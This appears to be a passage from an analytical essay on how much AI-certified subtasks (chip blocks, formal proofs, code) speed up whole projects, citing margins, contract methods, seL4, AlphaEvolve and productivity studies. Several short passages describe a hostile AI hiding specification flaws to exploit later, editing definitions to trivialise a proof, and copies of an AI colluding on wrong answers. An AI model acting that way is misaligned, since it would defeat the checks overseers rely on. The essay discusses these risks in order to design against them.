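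Profit margins vary widely across the rest of the chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, had a gross margin of 44% in 2005, by Linden and colleagues' figures, and about 56% in 2024. Linden and colleagues described the royalties on Arm's processor designs, then between $0.35 and $2 a chip, as almost pure gross profit, and Arm's gross margin is still above 90%. But Arm spends heavily on engineers, and its operating margin in the year to March 2025 was only about 20%. Cadence, which sells software for designing and checking chips, had a gross margin of over 80% in 2024 and an operating margin of a little under 30%. Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, had a gross margin of about 11% in the year to June 2025.

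Memory shows most clearly how profit can change while the contribution stays the same. Dedrick and colleagues noted that memory makers swing between glut and scarcity because they can't easily match supply to demand. In 2005 Hynix had an operating margin of 25%, while Spansion lost 14 cents on every dollar of sales. The American memory maker Micron made a gross loss in its 2023 fiscal year and had a gross margin of about 40% two years later, though computers needed memory just as much in the bad year. In October 2026 Nvidia was committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase came mainly from agreements to buy memory over several years, which buyers sign when they are worried about running short. Jones likewise writes that weak links are the source of scarcity and therefore earn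 high returns.

These firms are hard to sort into sellers of architecture, sellers of parts and assemblers. Nvidia's chips are parts of other companies' data centres, but Nvidia also sells whole racks of connected processors and decides how the pieces work together. Arm sells blocks of chip design, and it also sells the instruction set that programmers and chip designers have to follow, which is an interface in the strict sense. TSMC manufactures to order, but its rules determine which shapes a designer can draw. Cadence supplies some of the checkers that certified design would depend on. Only Supermicro, which has the lowest margin of these firms, fits a single label reasonably well.

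Christensen's 2004 forecast for the chip industry is another test, with mixed results. He cited an estimate that factories could fit 60% more transistors on a given area of silicon each year, while designers had the time and money to use only 20% more. He therefore expected most customers to stop needing the fastest processors, and profits to move from processor and equipment makers to device makers and to factories that could deliver custom chips quickly. TSMC's rising margin fits the forecast about factories. But AI customers have wanted all the performance they could get, and ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, still has a gross margin of about 50%.

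### What cheap certified parts would do to profits

An invented example shows how these figures would change if an AI made certified parts cheap. A company sells a device for €300. It buys a circuit design for €100 per device from the only firm able to produce it, whose costs are €40. Then any firm with a suitable AI becomes able to supply an equally good design, with a proof that it meets the specification, and competition cuts the price to €5.

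| € per device | Before | After, if the device maker has no close rivals | After, if rival device makers can buy the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the device | 300 | 300 | 205 |
| Price of the circuit design | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain to the device maker | | 95 | 0 |
| Gain to customers | | 0 | 95 |

The device works exactly as it did before and would still be useless without the circuit. But the old supplier's €60 profit has gone, so the circuit would seem almost worthless if judged by the profit it earned. The AI saved at least €35 per device in real costs, and the other €60 was only a transfer of the old supplier's profit. If rival device makers can buy the same design, the whole gain goes to customers and does not appear in any company's accounts.

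If block designers' profits fell and architects' profits rose, that would therefore not show that the designers' work had never mattered or that architecture had improved. One would expect low profits on certified parts if the AI worked well. The same caution applies to the AI's supplier, which might earn little if several companies offered equally capable systems, or a great deal if only one did. Scarce human checking, which Catalini and colleagues expect to limit the use of AI, might become profitable for the same reason memory has.

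Current profits are more useful as a sign of what buyers can't easily replace, and so of what would stay scarce if certified design became cheap. Memory makers and TSMC earn their margins largely from factories that take years and billions of dollars to build, and better circuit designs wouldn't provide those factories. A rival with unlimited certified blocks might match Nvidia's circuits sooner, but would still have to get memory, reserve capacity at TSMC and persuade customers to move software written for Nvidia's chips. Arm looks more exposed, since an AI could design processor cores that provably follow Arm's instruction set, though companies might still have to pay Arm for the right to use the instruction set.

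*Who profits from industry 4.0*, a study of robots, sensors and AI in car manufacturing, argues that factory owners can keep profit from moving to outside suppliers of automation and data analysis. Owners know the circumstances behind their production data, and can use that advantage if they give shop-floor workers more say in developing the automation. A chip company that writes its own specifications might have a similar advantage over its AI supplier, because it would know the reason for each requirement.

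## Whether architecture and integration can be made checkable

The calculations so far have mostly held the uncertified remainder of the invented chip project fixed at 45 engineer-years. If better methods halved it, the gain from free blocks at e = 0 would rise from 2.2 times to 4.4. Engineers have tried to shrink this remainder by writing contracts between parts, checking whole systems against short rules, scoring complete designs in simulation and, more recently, using AI to help with the specifications.

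### Contracts between parts

*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines an *assume-guarantee contract* as a pair (A, G), where A is what a part may assume about its inputs and G is what it must then deliver. A part meets the contract if G is true whenever A is true, so its designer isn't responsible for what happens when A is false.

Suppose a chip's camera block sends pictures to a memory block, and the customer requires that the chip never lose picture data.

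| Block | May assume | Must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The power is on | It sends at most 8 megabytes in any 10 milliseconds |
| Memory | The power is on, and it receives at most 10 megabytes in any 10 milliseconds | It stores every byte it receives |

An AI designs both blocks and proves that each meets its contract. A program then compares the contracts. The camera guarantees at most 8 megabytes in 10 milliseconds, which is within the 10 megabytes the memory assumes, so the memory's guarantee holds and the chip loses no data while the power is on. Nobody has to simulate the two blocks together, and the company can later use any other camera that sends at most 10 megabytes in 10 milliseconds.

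Many parts depend on each other. The memory might need the camera to pause on request, while the camera might need the request to come early enough. Both could then break their guarantees at once, and each designer could blame the other. Engineers avoid this circularity by applying contracts moment by moment, so that a part must keep its guarantee as long as its assumption has held.

Contracts also help after a failure. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a method for finding the cause of a system's failure by looking for the part whose contract is broken. Such a method could have helped Wentworth's maker of the yellow connector.

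The camera and memory contracts don't cover heat. Both proofs treat every signal as arriving before the next tick of the chip's clock, but transistors slow down when they get hot. Suppose the memory's signals arrive on time only below 85°C, and the camera beside it heats it to 95°C during a long recording. Some signals then arrive late and the chip loses data, even though both proofs are valid and the comparison of the contracts was correct.

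The company can add a temperature limit to the memory's assumptions and a power limit to the camera's guarantees. But the memory's temperature depends on every block nearby, including blocks that never exchange data with it, so the new limits link parts that the architects had separated. Someone also has to realise that heat matters and then calculate how many degrees each watt adds.

### What an incomplete contract costs

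Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, measured the effect of leaving such things out. Their simulated warehouse robot has to drive 12 metres and stop at a dock without coming within 40 centimetres of a worker who walks across its path. They kept every part of the robot except the controller, which turns the positions of the robot and nearby people into speed and steering commands. The other parts work properly only under certain conditions. For example, the system that detects people is accurate only if the robot turns slowly enough while somebody is in view.

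One version of the controller's requirement covered only the mission and assumed that the other parts worked perfectly. Damera and colleagues calculated another version from the requirement for the whole robot and the contracts of the other parts. This calculation, called a *quotient*, gives the weakest requirement on a missing part that still makes the whole system work. For the chip's camera, that requirement would be to send at most 10 megabytes in any 10 milliseconds, which nobody could guess from a description of the pictures customers want. Damera and colleagues then tightened the controller's calculated requirement so that it used only signals the controller receives.

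| Requirement | Controllers accepted, out of 384 | Unsafe controllers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Mission only | 112 | 88 |
| Calculated from the contracts | 12 | 0 |

A controller counts as unsafe if the robot breaks its requirement when the other parts perform as badly as their contracts allow. Under the mission-only requirement, a language model first picked a safe controller, then picked unsafe ones in 3 of 20 further tries. One of the unsafe controllers passed all 30 standard simulations that Damera and colleagues ran. When they deliberately pushed the other parts towards the limits of their contracts, the robot came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once within 14 centimetres. With the controller that the model picked under the calculated requirement, the robot stayed more than 1.4 metres away.

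The calculated requirement was stricter than necessary. Of 288 simpler controllers, 24 were safe, but only 12 of those met the requirement. When Damera and colleagues allowed reports about people to be twice as old, 12 controllers were still safe, but none of them met the requirement.

The model also picked a safe controller when its instructions were in plain English and included the other parts' limits. That was a single choice, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from listing the limits, which a careful engineer could do without any algebra. The limits came from measurements. The fastest measured approach of a worker's limb to the robot was 1.385 metres per second, so the contract allows for 1.5, and the proof doesn't cover a worker who lunges faster. Damera and colleagues had to change four of the limits and repair one of the parts before the contracts held. The calculation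 saved an engineer from writing the controller's requirement by hand, but people still had to find out how each part behaves.

### Checking a whole system

Some properties are easy to describe for a whole system but hard to divide among its parts. For example, a company may want its payroll server to be unreachable from any computer outside its offices. This depends on thousands of lines of router and firewall settings, written by different people in different years. Batfish, an open-source tool, uses these settings to work out how the network would forward traffic, then checks whether any message could get through. Amazon's cloud service checks its customers' access policies in a similar way. A program turns each policy into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether the policy would allow any request from an outsider.

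These tools check integration directly. An untrusted AI could propose settings for an entire network, and the operator could accept them if they passed. The specification would be a few sentences long however complicated the network was, so the c in the chip calculations would be very small here.

The tool's answer is only as accurate as its model of the devices. A firmware bug, an overloaded link or a broken cable could still cut off the payroll server or expose it. A network can satisfy every rule and still be slower or more expensive than it should be.

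### seL4

The best-known proof about a large piece of working software concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. Its designers proved that the code does exactly what a formal specification requires. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that the kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and that the verification took about 22 person-years. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, reports 12 person-years for 8,500 lines, or about $350 a line and roughly $3 million in all. The 22 person-years probably include work on methods and tools that later projects could reuse.

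The seL4 team also found that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If so, dividing a system into ten equal modules would cut the effort to a tenth, since 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10. Even if the new interfaces made the specifications 50% longer, the effort would fall to less than a quarter. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* recommends building the rest of an operating system from small modules with narrow interfaces, which people can verify one at a time. An architect can therefore choose a design partly because it is easy to check. However, the rule comes from proofs that people wrote laboriously, and nobody knows whether it holds for proofs written by AI.

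According to *HYDRA* (2017), seL4's proof assumes that:

- the assembly code is correct;
- the hardware works as documented, and nobody has tampered with it;
- the code that manages the processor's caches is correct;
- the code that loads the kernel is correct;
- no untrusted device can write directly to memory;
- nobody can learn secrets by timing the kernel's operations.

This list can change. *It's Time* (2016) reports that the proofs had reached the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer had to trust the program that translates C into binary. Researchers had also calculated the longest time the kernel's operations could take, though only for one family of processors. A proof of correct results doesn't cover this timing.

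But Yu and Jia (2025) point out in *Truth Without Comprehension* that seL4 and CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, still depend on firmware and physical hardware that nobody audits rigorously. seL4 is also only the core of an operating system, and its proof doesn't cover the programs outside it that handle complicated jobs such as memory management.

The effort required for proof also influenced the kernel's design. *It's Time* reports that the maintainers promise to reverify every change, so they accept only changes that make the kernel useful to more people. A certified-subtasks-only AI could relax this constraint by greatly reducing the effort that much of the proof work takes. People would still have to write the specification and decide which assumptions to accept.

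### Scoring complete designs

A simulator can score a whole design, including the choice of parts and the connections between them. A program can then try thousands of arrangements and keep the best, which turns architecture into a search problem. Khazraee and colleagues did this with arrangements of accelerators, chips and servers.

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He considers a task easy to check when people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, and the score closely tracks quality and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions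 by repeatedly guessing and checking.

His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he notes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to check, so this record includes little work such as choosing a product. It is much stronger evidence for the claim that AI will master checkable tasks than for any claim about other tasks.

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing a thorough set of tests for a program. Building a simulator is another way to do this. A simulator can rank designs, and many copies can run at once, though a detailed simulation of a large chip can take far longer than a few seconds. The main weakness is that the score may not closely track the quality of the design.

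Rare cases may never come up in testing. Damera and colleagues calculate that if a design passes N independent runs that resemble real use, one can be 95% confident that its chance of failing in any run is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For 30 runs the limit is 9.5%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million runs.

Another reason is that a search favours designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose each design's score is its true value plus an error, and the values and errors follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's lead is then error. The table gives scores and values in standard deviations of true value above the average design.

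| Designs tried | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The wider the search, the more the simulator's score overstates the value of the winning design. Companies can reduce this error by using the simulator to find a few promising designs and then testing prototypes, although a realistic prototype of a new chip may mean paying for masks.

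No simulator includes everything that makes a design fit for its purpose. A program that simulates a phone can estimate battery life from a description of how people use it, but it can't show that customers would prefer a smaller phone. Someone has to decide which qualities count toward a design's score, and that decision specifies the whole product.

### Specifications that are wrong

Mathematicians have the best public data on mistakes in specifications, because they publish formal statements that anyone can inspect. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading journal. People translated the theorems into Lean and reviewed the translations by hand. Two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then checked the translations and found errors in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published paper had left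 out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. People confirmed and fixed all the problems before releasing the dataset.

An error rate of 22% after human review is high, and theorems are among the most exact specifications anyone writes. The blocks of a chip are usually much simpler, though, so their specifications may have a lower error rate. Once the statements were right, AI systems made quick progress, and by 2 October 2026 one had formally proved 40 of the 50.

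A mistake in a formal statement can make it easier to prove. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, gives the example of someone who wants to prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd but instead writes that every prime equal to 4 is odd. No prime equals 4, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean accepts a short proof of it. A chip specification could fail in the same way if it required a block to keep its data safe only under a combination of signals that never occurs.

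*h1* (2026) lists subtler mistakes in statements of famous problems. The formal version of a problem about the smallest triangle that three of a set of points can form let the same point serve as two corners, which gives a triangle with no area. *h1* also warns against letting a system edit a definition that the statement uses, because the system can then make the statement trivial. A company that used an untrusted AI would have to prevent it from editing any part of the specification, including the definitions.

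### AI as a critic of specifications

The audit of the Annals theorems shows that AI can find mistakes in specifications as well as exploit them. Another way to find them is to have AI try to satisfy the specification. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of open mathematical problems written in Lean. Its maintainers regularly run AI systems on the collection, and each run may solve a problem or reveal a faulty statement, which people then correct. By October 2026 the collection held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections, about one for every seven statements.

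Sometimes the original question is flawed. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether certain formulas take infinitely many values that no high power of a prime divides. Several attempts to write the question in Lean showed that it needed extra conditions, and mathematicians changed the wording. Engineers could benefit in the same way, because when an AI returns an absurd design that meets the specification, they can see what they forgot to ask for.

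Repairs can be quick when somebody notices the fault. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof by an AI system called Aristotle, but it was unclear whether the proof answered the version Erdős had intended. By 6 January, Aristotle had produced another proof, and mathematicians considered the problem solved.

A hostile AI would be a less reliable critic. People can confirm a mistake that it reports, much as Christiano argued about security holes, so its reports are safe to use. But if it reports no flaws, that is little evidence that there are none, because it could hide a flaw to exploit later.

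### Tests that reject correct work

Most companies specify software with tests, because formal specifications are rare outside specialised work. Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show how often such tests are wrong. Both covered benchmarks that give an AI the description of a real problem from a public software project and run hidden tests on its answer.

Three software engineers reviewed each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified to screen out unfair ones. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name the problem's description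 didn't give. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. An automated review supervised by a researcher found 200 faulty tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. In the discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reader who did his own audit put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

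Overly strict tests waste good work, but a company would notice that the AI kept failing and could investigate. Tests that check too little are more dangerous, because an incomplete part passes and nobody looks again. This was the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks according to the engineers who audited it, and in 4.1% according to the automated review.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a company that writes tests for its own use. The benchmarks' tests came from the records of finished projects, where programmers wrote them to check a particular change after discussing it with colleagues. Still, nobody noticed most of the faults until AI models improved enough that their remaining failures looked suspicious. A company that relied on an AI limited to certified subtasks would face the same problem, because its specifications would matter more as the AI improved.

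### Whether specifications get cheaper

AI can now draft formal specifications and find many of the mistakes in them. Wentworth's estimate that specifying a chunk of C code takes at least as much work as writing it therefore looks too pessimistic for problems that people can state exactly. But counts of mistakes don't measure the hours people spend reading and correcting each draft, and those hours determine c in the chip calculations.

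*Simpler User Interfaces in an AI Future* makes the optimistic case for software. It argues that user interfaces are hard to specify because human users have limited memories and follow fashion. If a program's users are other programs, its designers can model them exactly, and might even prove that the program and all its known users work well together. The essay concedes that finding out what users want is the hard part of most projects and has little to do with interfaces. Its argument applies much more to the software inside a phone network than to the phone.

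### A million steps

Even if every subtask has a perfect specification, somebody has to divide the project into subtasks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far AI can get once somebody has done that. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models had failed with more than five or six disks.

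Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with only the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position as input. They asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. They also threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since the model's reasoning had often gone wrong when it produced them. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

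If a model gets a move right with probability p, and the only competition is one wrong answer, the chance that the right answer first gets k votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, taking a single vote per move would almost certainly produce an error within a thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The real model erred far less than 1% of the time, so a lead of three was enough.

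The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but a few moves were unusually hard for every copy of the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Copies of an AI with aims of its own might also deliberately agree on a wrong answer, so a vote doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. A short program could have checked each move in this puzzle, and Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could also have solved it.

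The puzzle came already divided into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. They say they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether models can devise one. Ought's programmers, who did badly when they worked in relay, had neither a strategy nor obvious steps. In early experiments with a version that works out the division itself, Meyerson and colleagues report promising results on multiplying large numbers, another problem with well-known ways to divide it. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps, or would take too much computing to divide.

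## Whether cheap checkable work has sped up whole projects

Nobody has published results from a large project that limited its AI to certified subtasks. The nearest evidence comes from systems whose answers a program scores or proves correct, and from software teams whose AI tools write code quickly but don't certify it. These cases show how much of the gain on individual parts has carried over to the finished product.

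### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. Language models change some of the better ones, another program runs and scores the results, and the best go back into the collection. The user typically supplies the scoring program, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). People also write the instructions and the starting program, so people, not the AI, decide what to improve and what counts as an improvement.

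The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reported the gains itself in 2025, and its engineers supplied the scoring in each case.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | How Google scored it | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | A simulator that replays past workloads | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered, on average |
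| An arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Area and power use, with tests that the circuit still did its job | Unnecessary bits removed |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models | Running time | Routine 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |

The last row shows that a large gain on one part may speed up the whole only slightly. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that shortened training by only 1%, the routine had been taking up about a twentieth of it, and even removing the routine entirely would have saved only about 5%. The optimization itself took far less time, with days of automated experiments replacing weeks of expert effort.

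The circuit improvement was smaller than it sounds, because the design software that Google runs later would have removed the same bits. The scheduling rule is probably worth a lot of money, since 0.7% of Google's computers is a large number, but it saved hardware and didn't make any project finish sooner. All three gains were in systems whose architecture Google had already settled, which is where Baldwin and Clark would expect cheap attempts to improve parts to succeed. Google also chose to report these successes, so they don't show how often such a search finds nothing useful.

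*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a later Google paper, applies the system to a kind of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A programmer again writes the instructions, the starting code and the scoring program.

Writing a good scoring program can take much longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw the first results. Brooks described the same process in commercial software when he wrote about debugging the specification. The experts were learning a new tool on hard problems, so an engineer scoring a familiar circuit would presumably need far less time.

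### Mathematics

Mathematics has produced the largest supply of certified answers that took little computing. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription.

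Mathematicians had posed the questions, often decades earlier. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems because it had run out of harder tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI also judged which results were significant enough to publish and did not publish its prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, which is only a rough guess, the model succeeded at about one problem in eleven.

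Many of the answers came without certificates. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Lean would have caught the sign error. It can't check whether a result is new or important, though, and mathematicians have yet to confirm most of the claims independently.

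Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a smaller test under stricter rules. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 open problems posed or studied by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. An AI had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean without network access, and a separate program designed to resist cheating checked the proof. For a single theorem, this is almost exactly the certified-subtasks-only arrangement.

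*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that five models each made one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more.

The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. As in drug development, most of the money went on failures. A checker saves people from reading wrong proofs, but it doesn't remove the cost of producing them.

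The certificate can also take a lot of work to produce. An earlier OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points with an 18-page argument, but the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines. The argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had put into Lean, so the formal version had to include a full proof of it. Later proofs can reuse that work, so formalization should get easier as the library of formal results grows.

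The limits are also changing quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release.

Most claims about the value of these results concern mathematics itself. In a statement reprinted by Human Progress, OpenAI said the problems behind ten results it announced in August were all of substantial interest to mathematicians in their fields. Quanta Magazine reports that after one AI result, related techniques solved other important problems within days. The practical claims are about the future. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), for example, says that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. That is plausible, but the article doesn't identify a drug or machine that arrived sooner.

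In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob expected a theorem-proving machine to put some fields decades ahead but his own only days ahead. The 2026 results fit the first half of his guess, because Erdős left hundreds of precisely stated questions for a machine to work through. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi argues that the barrier to a result is often just asking the right question. But a proved theorem can be a finished product in mathematics, whereas a proved circuit is still only one part of a chip. These results are good evidence of how easy it can become to get certified answers, but very weak evidence about integration.

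### From code to releases

Software provides better evidence about whole projects because developers record nearly every step between writing a line of code and shipping a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Developers there group their edits into *commits*, ask colleagues to review a set of commits in a *pull request*, and package the software for users as a *release*.

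The paper compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and return a pull request. Demirer and his co-authors matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

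| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3 times |

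Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but shipped only 30% more releases. The gain shrinks too steeply and too regularly between code and releases to be an accident of one measure. Adopting a tool might coincide with a busy period, so the paper ran the same analysis on two tools that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software to run on any machine, raised them by 23%, much less than the 109% increase from supervised agents.

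The exact figures are less certain. The last column adds up estimates from different groups of developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025. The average also weights hobbyists and professionals equally. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by only 62% among the most active. The release estimates could include only developers who had released something shortly before adopting a tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, while the gains for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero and too imprecise to distinguish from it.

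Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a release counts once whether it fixes a typo or adds ten features. If AI lets developers put more into each release, their output has grown by more than 30%.

The paper's data from app stores partly answer this objection. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Yet the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new iPhone apps that received fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%.

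One explanation is that the extra apps are poor. Another is that people have only so much attention for new apps, so even excellent ones would mostly take users from each other. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use. In either case, making code easier to write did not produce much more of what users wanted within about a year.

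### What the weak-link formula predicts

The formula for free block work needs two numbers, the elasticity of substitution e and the share s of the work that becomes free. From the autocomplete figures, Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that e is about 0.25 and that each stage depends about 75% on the output of the stage before it and 25% on effort at the stage itself. Five stages follow the writing of code, so if only writing becomes free, s is 0.75⁵, or 24% of a release. If all the work up to and including the pull request becomes free, s is 0.75², or 56%.

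The table applies the two gain formulas with e = 0.25. The middle row uses Brooks's rule of thumb that coding and the first round of tests take 42% of a project.

| Work that becomes free and unlimited | Share s | Releases if people don't move to other work | Releases if they move and do it equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 24% | 1.09 times | 1.4 times |
| Coding and early tests, by Brooks's rule | 42% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
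| Everything up to the pull request | 56% | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |

The measured gain from autocomplete was 1.10 times, which is almost the figure in the first row. By this formula, tripling the amount of code was almost as good as having unlimited code, so more code can't explain why supervised agents raised releases by 20%. Demirer and his co-authors think the agents also helped with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. The agents did raise files, commits and pull requests by far more than extra code alone would have.

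The agreement on autocomplete isn't an independent test, because the two numbers were chosen to fit the same data. The paper describes its model as highly stylised and its estimates as suggestive. If much of the extra code was padding, the useful increase was smaller than 228% and the true elasticity is probably higher than 0.25. Still, Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3 for the whole economy, based on quite different evidence.

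The combined gain of 1.3 times is much closer to the column where people don't move than to the one where they do. Developers who saved time on code apparently didn't turn most of that time into releases. Some may have spent it on improvements that the release count doesn't include, and others may have had no reason to release more often. If companies learn to move people towards the later stages, the same tools could help much more than they have so far.

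### Review

Somebody has to check code that arrives without a certificate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when a software firm suddenly had much more of it. The firm's chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and uses colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for general trends.

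The company reached its target after ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with experience, doubling after roughly nine months. With stricter controls for the calendar month, the increase was closer to 1.5 times the original output. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests also grew larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

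Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months, automated reviewers covered more of the changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the company didn't have to undo or fix merged changes more often than before. Perhaps much of the earlier review had caught little, or automated review was good enough to replace it. Some faults, especially in how the parts fit together, may also take longer than a few months to show up.

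The gains were largest in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. The company's core program dates from 2012, and changing it presumably depends on more undocumented decisions. The program resembles the densely connected core files that MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin found hard to replace. But the newer repositories also use different programming languages, which might suit the AI better.

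He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged experiments with them. They found that pull requests per developer doubled, but they didn't count releases or sales, so their result is compatible with the much smaller rise in releases on GitHub.

Other studies find that reviewing AI code takes extra effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. It also cites a study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. Automation can reduce this work, but in one study at Google, machine-suggested edits resolved only 7.5% of reviewers' comments.

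### Changes that pass the tests

Tests are the nearest thing to a certificate in ordinary software, but passing them is often not enough for a change to be accepted. The research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three software projects to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and decide whether they would accept them, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

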